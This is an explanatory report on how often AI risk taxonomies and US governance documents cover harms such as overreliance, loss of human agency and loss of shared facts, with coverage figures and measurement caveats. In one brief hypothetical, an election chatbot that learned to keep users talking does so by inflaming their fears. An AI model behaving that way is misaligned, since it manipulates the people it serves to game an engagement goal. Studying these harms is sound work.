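# How far AI risk frameworks cover harms to shared information and human autonomy

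## What are information-ecosystem and autonomy harms, and what is a risk taxonomy?

An artificial intelligence (AI) risk taxonomy is a list that sorts the possible harms of AI systems into categories. Some of these harms are familiar, such as a hiring program that marks down women or a medical system that fails on an unusual patient. Others are harder to trace to one victim or one faulty output. Information-ecosystem harms damage the whole body of news, knowledge and discussion that a society relies on. Autonomy harms weaken people's ability to judge and decide for themselves.

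Many kinds of organisation write these lists. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) gathered 74 documents that set out AI risks, including texts from Google DeepMind, IBM, the insurer Allianz, the US standards agency NIST and the British government. They used these to build a common classification, the MIT AI Risk Repository, with seven domains and 24 subdomains.

Strictly, a harm is damage and a risk is the possibility of it, but writers on the subject often use the two words interchangeably. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) classes a harm as actual when public reports state that it happened, and as potential when they suggest that it is reasonably likely.

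### What people use taxonomies for

The basic purpose of a risk taxonomy is to anticipate harms. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) argued in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* that listing a problem helps developers act before it occurs. Most of the group worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and they wanted their taxonomy to guide both public debate and decisions inside AI companies.

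Slattery and colleagues suggest that developers use the 24 subdomains as a checklist at design reviews, and that regulators use them to clarify vague legal terms such as "high-risk AI systems". They also suggest that auditors organise audits around the seven domains and take test scenarios from the individual risks. These recommendations don't show how many developers or auditors work this way, but some uses are on record. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI failures and misuse, labels its entries with the Repository's categories. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) builds on the taxonomy by Weidinger's group to count harms that have already happened.

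Testing is the clearest example of why an omission might matter. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) describes a directed test, in which the tester selects a target, such as a risk of harm, turns it into something observable, measures it, and judges the result against a standard of what is good enough. Testers are unlikely to select a risk that nobody has listed. Omissions matter in the same way when a law or company policy serves as a risk framework, meaning any document that sets out which AI risks an organisation or state should attend to. A duty to assess the listed risks does not cover unlisted ones.

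If a framework doesn't mention a harm, that doesn't prove its drafters neglected it. They may have left it out because another law deals with it, or they may cover it under a different name. Terms also vary in meaning. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which means protection from a model leaking personal training data in one document and freedom from government surveillance in another. Comparing frameworks therefore requires fixed definitions.

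### Six categories that are easy to confuse

Six of the Repository's subdomains concern what people believe and who makes their decisions. The table condenses the definitions by Slattery and colleagues.

| Number | Category | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | False or misleading information | AI systems produce or spread errors that nobody intended, and people believe them |
| 3.2 | Pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | Personalised AI output encloses people in "filter bubbles" that match their existing beliefs, and groups stop sharing a common picture of reality |
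| 4.1 | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | People use AI for propaganda, censorship or mass spying, to steer politics, opinion or behaviour |
| 4.3 | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | People use AI to gain a personal advantage over others, for instance by impersonation, blackmail or working on a victim's beliefs |
| 5.1 | Overreliance and unsafe use | Users trust or depend on an AI system, practically or emotionally, in ways that it doesn't warrant |
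| 5.2 | Loss of human agency and autonomy | People hand key decisions to AI systems, or the systems take decisions in ways that reduce human control |

The numbers follow the published paper. On the Repository's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* lists fraud and targeted manipulation as 4.2 instead.

Suppose that millions of people consult the same chatbot in the weeks before a national election. A first-time voter asks when registration closes, and she misses the deadline because the chatbot gives her the date from the previous election. This is false information (3.1), though nobody intended it. Weidinger and colleagues explained in 2021 why such errors are to be expected. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns which words are likely to follow which, and a likely sentence can be false. A model trained on "Leila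 owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat".

Suppose the chatbot also adapts its account of the campaign to each user's leanings. Two neighbours ask what happened in the televised debate and are told of different events, and after the vote they can't agree on whether the count was fair. This is an example of loss of consensus reality (3.2). The Repository's short definition mentions personalised misinformation, but the longer description also covers people who mostly see news and opinions that fit what they already believe, and people who meet so much unreliable material that they stop trusting information or institutions at all. Under the longer description, the chatbot could cause this harm using only true statements, by choosing different facts for each neighbour.

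The difference affects how researchers can detect the harm. Weidinger and colleagues proposed in 2023 to study AI systems at three layers, and used misinformation as their example. At the first layer, researchers question the model to see whether it produces false statements. At the second, they study people using the model to see whether those people are misled. At the third, they study the society, because effects on public knowledge also depend on such things as fact-checking institutions and the norms of public debate. A wrong registration date shows up at the first layer, but the neighbours' quarrel may not show up until the third.

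In the same election, a foreign intelligence service uses the chatbot to write ten thousand messages from invented citizens, all claiming that polling stations in one city have closed. This is disinformation at scale (4.1), and unlike the registration error, it is intentional. Weidinger and colleagues suggested in their 2021 paper that the largest danger of this kind may be a false impression of majority opinion, and pointed to a 2017 US government consultation on internet regulation that automated submissions had overwhelmed. Disinformation can also pollute the information ecosystem, but Slattery and colleagues assigned each risk only to its most relevant subdomain, so a document that warns only of propaganda campaigns may count under 4.1 and not under 3.2.

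A swindler uses the chatbot to imitate a man's daughter, asks him for a campaign donation, and keeps the money. This belongs to fraud and targeted manipulation (4.3), which differs from 4.1 roughly in scale and purpose, though the border isn't sharp. Campaign messages tuned to each voter's personality are hard to place. Weidinger and colleagues discussed them in 2021 alongside scams, but the Repository's description of 4.1 includes microtargeting, which means using personal data to tailor messages to individuals.

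Overreliance (5.1) concerns the user rather than the chatbot. For example, a voter has an official letter with the address of her polling station, but she goes to a different address because a chatbot gave it to her. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as relying on a language model beyond its warranted capabilities, either by accepting wrong output or by delegating a decision inappropriately. The paper distinguishes this behaviour from trust, which is an attitude, and from dependence, which is a lasting habit of letting the system replace one's own judgement and learning. The Repository puts all three, and emotional attachment, into one subdomain.

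Finally, a voter asks the chatbot whom to vote for, follows its suggestion, and does the same at every later election. The advice may fully suit his interests. Lost agency (5.2) differs most clearly from ordinary overreliance in that its definition does not require any error. Whether he has lost anything is open to dispute, since people have long voted as a party, a newspaper or a spouse advised. Slattery and colleagues accept that delegation can be beneficial, but count it as a risk where it is unconstrained or inappropriate. They include people who lose the ability to think problems through or whose lives take a course they would not have chosen, and organisations that hand control to AI systems to cut costs or keep up with competitors.

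Safety harms and discrimination harms are the usual points of comparison. A safety harm comes from an AI system that fails, pursues unintended goals or has dangerous capabilities (subdomains 7.1 to 7.3). The election chatbot would cause a safety harm if it broke down on polling day, or if it had learned to keep users talking and did so by inflaming their fears. Domain 7 also covers opaque systems, the welfare of AI systems and interactions among many AI systems. The dangerous capabilities in 7.2 include persuasion and manipulation, so a developer can test for persuasion as a safety matter without mentioning the information ecosystem.

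Discrimination harms are unequal treatment, misrepresentation or worse performance for some groups of people (1.1 and 1.3). For example, the chatbot's answers about voting might be less accurate in Spanish than in English. Domain 1 also includes exposure to toxic content (1.2), which need not involve discrimination.

### How to measure overreliance

Of the six categories, overreliance has the most developed measures. The overreliance rate is how often people follow the AI when it is wrong, and the underreliance rate is how often they reject it when it is right. Underreliance can also cause harm. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, with possibly fatal results.

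To separate reliance from mere agreement, researchers often ask people for their own answer first. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses only the cases in which a person's first answer differs from the AI's:

- Overreliance rate = switches to a wrong AI answer ÷ all cases in which the AI was wrong
- Underreliance rate = refusals to switch to a right AI answer ÷ all cases in which the AI was right

In a hypothetical test, voters answer 300 yes-or-no questions about election rules, see a chatbot's answers, and may then change their own. Their first answers differ from the chatbot's on 100 questions. The chatbot is wrong on 20 of these, and the voters switch to its answer 5 times, so the overreliance rate is 5 ÷ 20, or 25%. It is right on the other 80, and the voters keep their wrong answer 16 times, so the underreliance rate is 16 ÷ 80, or 20%.

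Both rates are needed because a voter who always adopted the chatbot's answer would have an underreliance rate of zero and an overreliance rate of 100%, yet would still score well overall if the chatbot were accurate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) argues that such users merely comply, whereas appropriate reliance means telling good advice from bad and acting accordingly.

Published rates also depend heavily on the denominator. Suppose that on the 200 questions where voters and chatbot agreed, both were right 180 times. The voters' first answers were then right 200 times in all, and the chatbot talked them out of a right answer 5 times. That is 2.5% of all their right first answers, but 25% of the 20 where the chatbot disagreed. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with AI help, used the broader base. AI misled the teams in 1.7% of the cases where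 they had been right at first, and they missed 3.9% of the opportunities for help. That 1.7% isn't comparable with a figure calculated on the narrower base. In the same study, underreliance rose to 64.5% when one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, because teams trusted the AI that agreed with them. The formula counts this as relying on AI too little, although the teams were relying on the wrong AI.

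Weidinger and colleagues suggested in 2021 that a model that is right 99% of the time may be a greater hazard than one that is right half the time, because people would come to rely on it heavily. A simple count of errors can support this. In a million answers, the more accurate model makes 10,000 errors, and if users follow nine in ten of its answers, 9,000 errors take effect. The less accurate model makes 500,000 errors. If wary users follow only one in a hundred of its answers, 5,000 errors take effect, but if they follow two in a hundred, 10,000 do. By count alone, then, the argument holds only if users almost entirely ignore the less accurate model. It is stronger if people also save their most important questions for the model they trust.

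These rates suit questions with a right answer, such as the address of a polling station, but there is no agreed error to count for a question like "which candidate should I support?" Ibrahim and colleagues add that influence builds up over many turns in a long conversation, and that users may accept part of a reply and reject the rest. They propose judging overreliance by outcomes instead, so that a person has overrelied if they relied on the model and did not get the result they wanted. This definition also covers personal advice, but researchers who use it will sometimes mistake bad luck for bad judgement.

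### Where the categories came from

The Repository's classification grew out of work by Weidinger's group. Their 2021 paper sorted 21 risks into six areas: discrimination and toxicity; information hazards such as privacy leaks; misinformation; malicious uses; human-computer interaction; and automation, access and the environment. It marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". The paper said misinformation could undermine society's "shared epistemology", its common ways of settling what is true, but only within its entry on false information. It described overreliance as a consequence of treating chatbots as if they were human. It deliberately left out superintelligence and other capabilities that Weidinger's group thought were several years away.

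*Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, a 2022 conference paper by the group, kept six similar areas. It moved cheaper and more effective disinformation from "anticipated" to "observed" but still listed overreliance as anticipated. In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues named one area "Human Autonomy & Integrity Harms".

Slattery and colleagues started from the 2022 version, tried to sort risks from other papers into it, and changed it where risks did not fit. After a first trial on 100 risks, they added a domain for the safety of AI systems and created separate entries for pollution of the information ecosystem (which became 3.2) and delegation of essential decisions to AI (which became 5.2). A document that closely follows the 2021 or 2022 list can therefore discuss the erosion of shared facts without a category for it.

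## How often do published AI risk taxonomies include these harms?

Slattery and colleagues found that about one in six AI risk taxonomies mentions pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality. About a third mention overreliance, and about a third mention loss of human agency. Nearly two-thirds mention unfair discrimination. These figures depend on which documents the team collected, how finely each document divides its risks, and how the coders distinguished between categories.

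### How the team found and coded the documents

In April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and seven servers where researchers post papers before peer review. They looked for texts that combined AI with words such as "framework" or "taxonomy" and with "risk", "harm" or "hazard". The search, together with references, citations and experts' suggestions, produced 17,288 records. Two people screened titles and abstracts using software that learns from each decision and moves likely candidates to the front. They stopped after 7,945 records, when relevant ones had stopped appearing. The team then read 91 texts in full and accepted 43.

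From May 2024 to December 2025, people recommended another 122 documents and the team accepted 31 of them, which brought the total to 74. Experts had suggested nine others earlier, so 40 of the 74 entered the collection through recommendations. The collection is therefore not a random sample of what organisations have written about AI risk.

To qualify, a document had to be in English and propose its own structured classification of AI risks that applied across sectors and countries. The team excluded commentaries, theses and book chapters. After registering their research plan, they added a rule excluding taxonomies devoted to a single category of risk.

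All but five of the accepted documents appeared after 2020, and most have a corresponding author at a university (40, compared with 15 in industry). The documents are not fully independent, because the collection includes three taxonomies by Weidinger's group and two successive versions of a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons.

The team copied 1,725 categories and subcategories of risk word for word from these documents. Three authors then assigned these entries to the 24 subdomains. They could place 1,506 of them (87%), but the rest gave too little detail or did not describe a risk.

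Coverage is the share of documents with at least one entry in a subdomain. The share of risks is the subdomain's portion of all coded entries. A document with one entry on overreliance and thirty on security attacks adds equally to the coverage of both, but adds thirty times as much to security's share of risks as to overreliance's.

| Category | Share of documents | Share of coded risks |
|---|---|---|
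| **Information and autonomy** | | |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality (3.2) | 16% | 1% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use (5.1) | 33% | 4% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy (5.2) | 34% | 3% |
| False or misleading information (3.1) | 37% | 3% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale (4.1) | 51% | 6% |
| **Points of comparison** | | |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation (1.1) | 63% | 6% |
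| Unequal performance across groups (1.3) | 16% | 1% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (4.2) | 60% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals, or misalignment (7.1) | 49% | 7% |
| Dangerous capabilities (7.2) | 26% | 5% |
| Lack of capability or robustness (7.3) | 56% | 8% |
| **Whole domains** | | |
| Misinformation (3) | 47% | 5% |
| Human-computer interaction (5) | 52% | 7% |
| Discrimination and toxicity (1) | 70% | 14% |
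| AI system safety, failures and limitations (7) | 78% | 26% |

Misinformation is the least common of the seven domains on both measures, but no document covers all 24 subdomains, and the median document covers only eight. The average subdomain appears in about 35% of documents. Overreliance and loss of agency are about as common as the average subdomain, and loss of consensus reality is about half as common. Only risks from interactions among many AI systems (7%) and the welfare of AI systems (3%) are clearly rarer.

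A low figure can also reflect a narrow category. Unequal performance across groups has the same 16% coverage as loss of consensus reality, but most documents cover discrimination under a related category, unfair discrimination, so the subject is not neglected. The same may be true of consensus reality if enough documents discuss it under false information or disinformation.

### The twelve documents that include loss of consensus reality

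Slattery and colleagues list how they coded each document, and twelve documents have an entry on loss of consensus reality. Four of the twelve are mainly about advanced AI and its largest or longest-term effects: Hendrycks and Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), where "x-risk" means existential risk; Clarke and Whittlestone's survey of AI's potential long-term impacts (2022); Maas's literature review on governing advanced AI (2023); and the British government's discussion paper *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023).

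These four lists are fairly short, with six to nine subdomains each. All four also include loss of human agency, but only the British paper includes discrimination. So some people who worry about catastrophe count the loss of a shared understanding of facts among the few risks they name, perhaps because a society that can't agree on facts would also struggle to respond to a catastrophe. However, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote with Thomas Woodside, has an entry for disinformation and influence at scale but none for loss of consensus reality.

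Four more of the twelve concern ethics and rights: a proposed ethical framework for the United Nations (2021), the 2023 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, *Generating Harms* (2023) by the US campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center, and Google DeepMind's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). The other four are a Chinese standards committee's safety framework (2024), a taxonomy of systemic risks by Uuk and colleagues (2025), and two works from the previous section, *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* and *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*.

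The Repository's long description of the category is based on only four of these documents: the UN framework, the DeepMind study, *Generating Harms* and *X-Risk Analysis*. According to the description, AI might divide people more than older recommendation systems did because an assistant can adapt more closely to its user, becomes part of daily life, and works in ways that are harder to see. As groups' beliefs about what is true diverge, they may grow more hostile and find it harder to discuss problems such as climate change or public health.

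Documents that include loss of consensus reality cover about twelve subdomains on average, compared with eight for the whole collection. But the longest list, by Gipiškis and colleagues (2024), has no entry for it, even though the list covers 20 of the 24 subdomains, including false information, disinformation, overreliance and loss of agency.

Influential taxonomies seem to include loss of consensus reality less often than others do. Slattery and colleagues rank the 20 most cited documents in their collection, and only one of them, the 2023 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, has an entry for it. Eight of the 20 have an entry for at least one of loss of consensus reality, overreliance and loss of agency. Citation counts are at best a rough guide to influence, because they favour older papers and miss most official and company reports.

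A document can also mention a harm without analyzing it carefully. The team recorded who or what each entry presents as the cause, and whether the harm is intended. For disinformation at scale, 72% of entries attribute the harm to people and 89% describe it as intentional. For unfair discrimination, 71% attribute it to the AI system and 78% describe it as unintended. For loss of consensus reality, 41% leave the cause unclear or don't attribute the harm solely to people or solely to AI systems, and 59% don't make the intent clear. For loss of agency, the figures are 50% and 48%. Some of this ambiguity may be accurate, since these harms often arise from interactions between people and AI systems. But it still leaves developers and regulators with less to act on than an entry that names a cause.

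### Has coverage grown since 2024?

The first release of the Repository, in August 2024, listed 777 risks from 43 documents. In an interview that month (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *MIT Researchers Create an AI Risk Repository*, 2024), project lead Peter Slattery said he was surprised that some risks were mentioned so rarely, such as loss of consensus reality, at 12%. That figure is now 16%.

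Five of the first 43 documents include the harm (12%), as do seven of the 31 that the team added later (23%). This difference doesn't show that concern is growing, because the two figures describe different collections. If the search had left out two of those seven for an unrelated reason and included two documents without the harm instead, the later figure would have been 16% and the total 14%.

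The later additions are also not all later writings. The British discussion paper, the survey of long-term impacts and the review by Maas date from 2022 and 2023, so they existed when the team made its original search. Sorting all 74 documents by the publication year that the team lists removes most of the apparent rise:

| Published | Documents | With an entry on loss of consensus reality |
|---|---|---|
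| Up to 2022 | 16 | 3 (19%) |
| 2023 | 26 | 4 (15%) |
| 2024 | 21 | 3 (14%) |
| 2025 | 11 | 2 (18%) |

There is no visible trend, although a modest one would be easy to miss with so few documents. Other figures also changed between releases. Coverage of privacy and security, for example, fell from above 70% in the 2024 release to 67% now, which is unlikely to mean that people stopped caring about privacy.

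At least one of overreliance, loss of agency and loss of consensus reality appears in 20 of the 42 documents published up to 2023 (48%) and in 19 of the 32 published after 2023 (59%). The increase would fit with the spread of chatbots since late 2022, but a difference of this size between two small groups could also be due to chance.

### How far the figures depend on coding

Slattery and colleagues checked their choice of documents more thoroughly than their coding of risks. In a trial, two screeners independently judged the same 23 records and agreed on 21. They also both assessed a tenth of the full texts and agreed on all of them. A single reviewer normally coded each risk and discussed it with the others when that seemed necessary. One author coded all 777 entries of the first release. When the paper appeared in March 2026, the team had not yet tested whether outsiders would classify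 the risks in the same way.

Such errors matter most for rare categories. If the coders missed three documents that belonged under loss of consensus reality, the true count would be 15 rather than 12, or 25% more. Adding three missed documents to unfair discrimination would raise its count by only about 7%.

The coding probably missed some mentions of these harms because each entry could count only once. An entry that discusses both false statements and their effect on society usually falls under only one of the two. Slattery and colleagues quote the warning about "shared epistemology" from the 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger's group, but they coded no entry in that taxonomy or in the group's 2021 paper as loss of consensus reality.

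NIST's 2024 profile of generative AI risks is another borderline case. The Repository codes its "information integrity" heading under false information or disinformation. Whether the heading should count depends on whether one uses the Repository's short definition of loss of consensus reality or its longer description, since only the longer one includes general distrust. Adding NIST's profile and the two papers by Weidinger's group would raise coverage from 12 documents to 15 (20%).

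The table of codings also gives an upper limit on coverage. Of the 74 documents, 49 (66%) have an entry in at least one of three categories: false information; loss of consensus reality; and disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale. Coverage would be 66% if all 49 mentioned lasting damage to the shared stock of knowledge. That is surely too high, since many of the entries concern a chatbot's factual errors or state surveillance. The realistic figure is between 16% and 66%, and probably nearer 16%, because authors who saw the erosion of shared facts as a separate problem would most likely have given it a separate entry.

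The collection excludes taxonomies that cover only one risk. This rule applies to all harms alike, so it would leave out both a classification of AI-assisted election propaganda and one of types of unfair decision. The rule suits the question of whether general lists include a harm, but it means the figures can't show how much specialists have written about that harm.

The share of risks is the weaker of the two measures. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI systems that reviews earlier taxonomies, notes that the Repository keeps equivalent concepts from different documents as separate entries. An idea therefore gains weight when many documents repeat it or one document splits it into many parts. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the 13 documents added in December 2024 contributed about 300 categories (roughly 23 per document),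 while the nine added in April 2025 contributed about 600 (roughly 67 per document). A few very detailed documents can substantially shift the share of risks without any change in how many organisations recognise a harm.

### Counting the three harms together

A claim that taxonomies neglect information-ecosystem and autonomy harms covers several subdomains, so testing it requires a combined figure. In the codings by Slattery and colleagues, 39 of the 74 documents (53%) have an entry for at least one of loss of consensus reality, overreliance, and loss of agency. Excluding the two documents with no codable risks raises the figure to 54%.

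Nearly all of this coverage involves harms to autonomy. Overreliance or loss of agency appears in 38 documents, and *Generating Harms* is the only document that includes loss of consensus reality without either of them. Only four documents include all three harms: the DeepMind study of AI assistants, the taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues, and the two works from the previous section.

The harms in each comparison group also need to be combined. For discrimination, adding unequal performance to unfair discrimination leaves coverage at about 63%, because the documents that include unequal performance also include unfair discrimination. For safety, 51 documents (69%) have an entry for misalignment, dangerous capabilities or lack of robustness. Combined coverage of the three information and autonomy harms is therefore 10 percentage points lower than for discrimination and 16 points lower than for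 safety. Both gaps are far smaller than the one between loss of consensus reality alone (16%) and discrimination (63%).

The gap with discrimination disappears when coverage is measured by share of risks. The three harms make up about 8% of coded entries, and the two discrimination subdomains about 7%. The discrimination domain as a whole reaches 14% only because it includes toxic content, such as hate speech and pornography, which alone makes up 8%. The three safety subdomains still account for much more, at about 20%.

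This weakens the general claim that taxonomies neglect these harms, since slightly more than half mention at least one of overreliance, lost agency or lost consensus reality. But they cover AI's effects on a society's ability to agree on facts much less often than its effects on an individual user's judgement. Of the 38 documents with an entry on overreliance or agency, 27 have none on loss of consensus reality.

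Coverage depends on which categories are counted. Adding false information, disinformation at scale, and fraud and targeted manipulation, to include all six categories defined in the previous section, raises it to 57 of 74 documents (77%). The documents cover the threat of propaganda to public knowledge fairly often, but they cover unintended damage from millions of ordinary chatbot conversations much less often.

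The MIT AI Risk Repository project notes that researchers use its classifications to find underexplored areas of AI risk. Counting mentions is a sensible way to start, but low coverage does not show that a harm deserves more attention. Writers may have overlooked the harm, or most may have considered it and thought it minor. The team did not record how likely or severe the risks are.

### What other reviews find

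Systematic reviews of this literature are scarce. Slattery and colleagues name two earlier ones, each confined to one kind of AI. Hagendorff's scoping review of the ethics of generative AI (2024) covers 14 subdomains, which makes it one of the broader documents in the collection. It includes overreliance but not loss of agency or loss of consensus reality. The review by McLean and colleagues (2023) of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks, covers misalignment, lack of robustness, competition among developers and failures of governance, but none of the information or autonomy harms.

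*AI Risk Categorization Decoded* (2024), or AIR 2024, by Zeng, Klyman and colleagues, is based on government regulations and company policies instead of academic papers. In the Repository's coding, it includes disinformation at scale, overreliance and loss of agency, but not loss of consensus reality, which is also the harm that academic lists most often omit.

The taxonomy of systemic risks by Uuk and colleagues is much more inclusive. Its 18 subdomains include entries for all three harms, as one might expect given its focus on large-scale effects on society. It isn't fully independent evidence, since Uuk and Slattery co-wrote both this taxonomy and the Repository paper.

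The best-known taxonomies at least have general headings related to these harms. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) counts DeepMind's taxonomy among the most widely used and lists its six main groups, including one on misinformation and one on human autonomy and integrity. The headings alone don't show whether either group covers the loss of a shared picture of reality.

Taxonomies may have such omissions partly because they reflect the work of the people who write and use them. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) report on a meeting of more than 45 AI specialists organised by Mozilla and Columbia University. They argue that existing taxonomies are biased and probably overrepresent the views of AI developers, and that safety discussions focus too much on people who use an AI system directly and too little on others whose lives it affects.

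Their own choice of topics shows how a harm can be left out without anyone dismissing it. They wanted to identify tools that developers could use immediately to prevent direct harm to individuals, so they kept child safety, harmful content, discrimination, privacy and basic attacks on models. They set aside the effects of AI on information ecosystems as vital but outside their scope. A developer can install a filter for hate speech or test a model for biased answers, but no comparable filter exists for a gradual loss of common ground among millions of people, many of whom use other companies' products.

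The Repository's data give only limited support to the idea that developers' influence explains the gap. Six of the 74 documents come from DeepMind, more than from any other organisation. Four of the six include overreliance and two include loss of consensus reality, both higher shares than in the collection as a whole. The two that include neither are a paper on testing models for extreme risks and a study of deliberate misuse, and their subjects would explain the omission as well as DeepMind's influence would.

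## Do laws, standards and official reports cover them?

American federal documents on AI mention harms to shared information and human autonomy much less often than security or reliability. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 of these documents. It found that 12% mention overreliance, 9% mention loss of human agency and 6% mention loss of consensus reality, compared with 49% that mention the security of AI systems. Only 13% of the documents mention unfair discrimination, which nearly two-thirds of academic taxonomies include.

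A document can mention these harms without obliging anyone to act. The EU, China and California have binding rules that bear on them, mostly about manipulation, labelling and emotional dependence. Few rules anywhere address a gradual loss of shared facts.

### How a language model classified the documents

The 684 documents come from a larger project by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which also runs the Repository, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's AGORA archive holds laws, bills, regulations, standards and similar texts that deal directly with AI. The project's pilot covered more than 950 of these texts, and the update described in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) covered more than 1,000.

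A language model read every document and scored it from 1 to 3 on each of the Repository's 24 risk subdomains. A score of 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk, 2 means it spends a few sentences at most on the risk and gives no specific measures, and 3 means it sets out measures with clear procedures, usually in a paragraph or more. The document has to address the risk itself, so a bill that creates an oversight board doesn't count under "governance failure" unless it describes how oversight might fail.

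To choose the model, CSET and the MIT team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents and picked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Six documents may be enough to show whether a model can follow the scoring rules, but they reveal little about how well it spots rare harms. If a harm appears in 6% of documents, a random sample of six will contain no example of it about 69% of the time.

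The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to record coverage wherever a text uses governance language. The problem is worst for the category "governance failure". On its *AI Governance Map* web page, the Initiative says it cannot use this category's high ranking because the model doesn't interpret the category well enough. Hung and colleagues still count 267 documents under it, the second-highest total, and include governance among the risks that get the most attention. It isn't clear whether the model overstates coverage of overreliance or loss of consensus reality to the same extent. A systematic validation was still under way when the Initiative released results based on the archive as of 23 March 2026.

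Most of the documents are American, and many never became law. Most are what the MIT AI Risk Initiative calls hard law, meaning texts that courts or authorities could enforce once enacted. Of these, 43% are enacted, 46% are defunct and the rest are still proposals.

### What US federal documents mention

Across the full set of about 1,000 documents, the five most common subdomains are security, governance failure, robustness, privacy and transparency. The five rarest are AI welfare, interactions among AI systems, the devaluation of human effort, concentration of power and environmental harm. Overreliance, loss of agency and loss of consensus reality are in neither group.

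Hung and colleagues give exact counts for the enacted and proposed federal documents whose last major activity was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

| Category | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI system security (2.2) | 332 (49%) | 73 |
| Lack of capability or robustness (7.3) | 261 (38%) | 71 |
| Privacy (2.1) | 184 (27%) | 48 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale (4.1) | 130 (19%) | 50 |
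| Dangerous capabilities (7.2) | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| False or misleading information (3.1) | 91 (13%) | 25 |
| Unfair discrimination (1.1) | 87 (13%) | 37 |
| Unequal performance across groups (1.3) | 84 (12%) | 32 |
| **Overreliance and unsafe use (5.1)** | 82 (12%) | 24 |
| **Loss of human agency and autonomy (5.2)** | 64 (9%) | 16 |
| **Loss of consensus reality (3.2)** | 41 (6%) | 12 |
| Misalignment (7.1) | 38 (6%) | 10 |

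Among all 24 subdomains, overreliance ranks 14th, loss of agency 15th and loss of consensus reality 16th. (The paper's appendix also gives 160 documents for fraud and 112 for cyberattacks and weapons, but it prints each one's definition beside the other's count, so those two figures may be the wrong way round.)

The percentages are lower than in the academic taxonomies partly because the documents are narrower. The median taxonomy covers eight subdomains, whereas the federal documents mention fewer than four on average. One document is a section of a flood-forecasting act that sets up a research fellowship and names AI as a possible topic, and it counts as much as a major executive order. Such a narrow text is unlikely to cover filter bubbles, so comparisons between categories are more informative than the percentages themselves.

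On that basis, the pattern resembles the one in the academic taxonomies, except for discrimination. Overreliance is close to the median subdomain, which appears in about 12.5% of the documents, and loss of consensus reality is about half as common as the median. Discrimination is far ahead of overreliance in the taxonomies but only five documents ahead here.

Far more documents mention robustness, a safety topic, than any of the three information and autonomy harms. Hung and colleagues don't report how many documents mention at least one of the three, but the figure must be between 82 and 187, or 12% to 27%. Even 27% is well below the 38% that mention robustness. Misalignment, another safety topic, appears in three fewer documents than loss of consensus reality, but that difference means little because a language model did the counting.

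Documents that mention these harms treat them in about as much detail as other technical risks. About 29% of the documents that mention loss of consensus reality or overreliance set out detailed measures, compared with 27% for robustness and 22% for security. The figure for unfair discrimination is higher, at 43%. The figure for consensus reality is based on 12 of 41 documents, so reclassifying four could lower it to 20% or raise it to 39%. Many of the 12 are probably not in force. If they became law at the same rate as the archive's hard law in general, about five did.

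Hung and colleagues suggest that governments write most about risks that fit established regulatory categories, such as privacy and security. Gaps tend to appear where harms are indirect or cumulative, or where nobody is clearly responsible. Loss of consensus reality fits this pattern well. The figures for discrimination fit it less well, since American law has dealt with discrimination for decades, but AGORA typically leaves out general laws that apply to AI without naming it, including most civil rights law. Existing law may instead explain the detail in the coverage of discrimination, because drafters can adapt known procedures for detecting unfair treatment but have no similar model for detecting a decline in shared knowledge.

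The figures may also be a poor measure of how well the documents cover ordinary users. In every risk domain, more than half of the documents also mention public administration, so many of those that discuss overreliance probably concern officials who use AI at work rather than people who ask a chatbot for advice at home.

### NIST's framework and the order to revise it

NIST's guidance describes these harms more fully than most American documents do. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Its 2024 companion for generative AI, NIST AI 600-1, lists twelve risks.

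One of the twelve is "human-AI configuration". It covers people who treat an AI system as if it were human, rely on it too much, become emotionally entangled with it or avoid it without good reason. It therefore includes underreliance as well as most of what the Repository calls overreliance.

Another is "information integrity". NIST warns that generative AI makes it easier to produce and spread material that doesn't separate fact from opinion or fiction, and to run disinformation campaigns. It also says false material can erode trust in genuine evidence, and gives the example of a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly pushed down the stock market. The category covers more than individual false statements, but NIST doesn't describe groups coming to believe different versions of reality.

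NIST's companion document lists about 200 suggested actions, such as recording where content came from and monitoring how people work with a system after its release. All are voluntary, so an organisation can follow NIST's guidance on security and ignore the rest.

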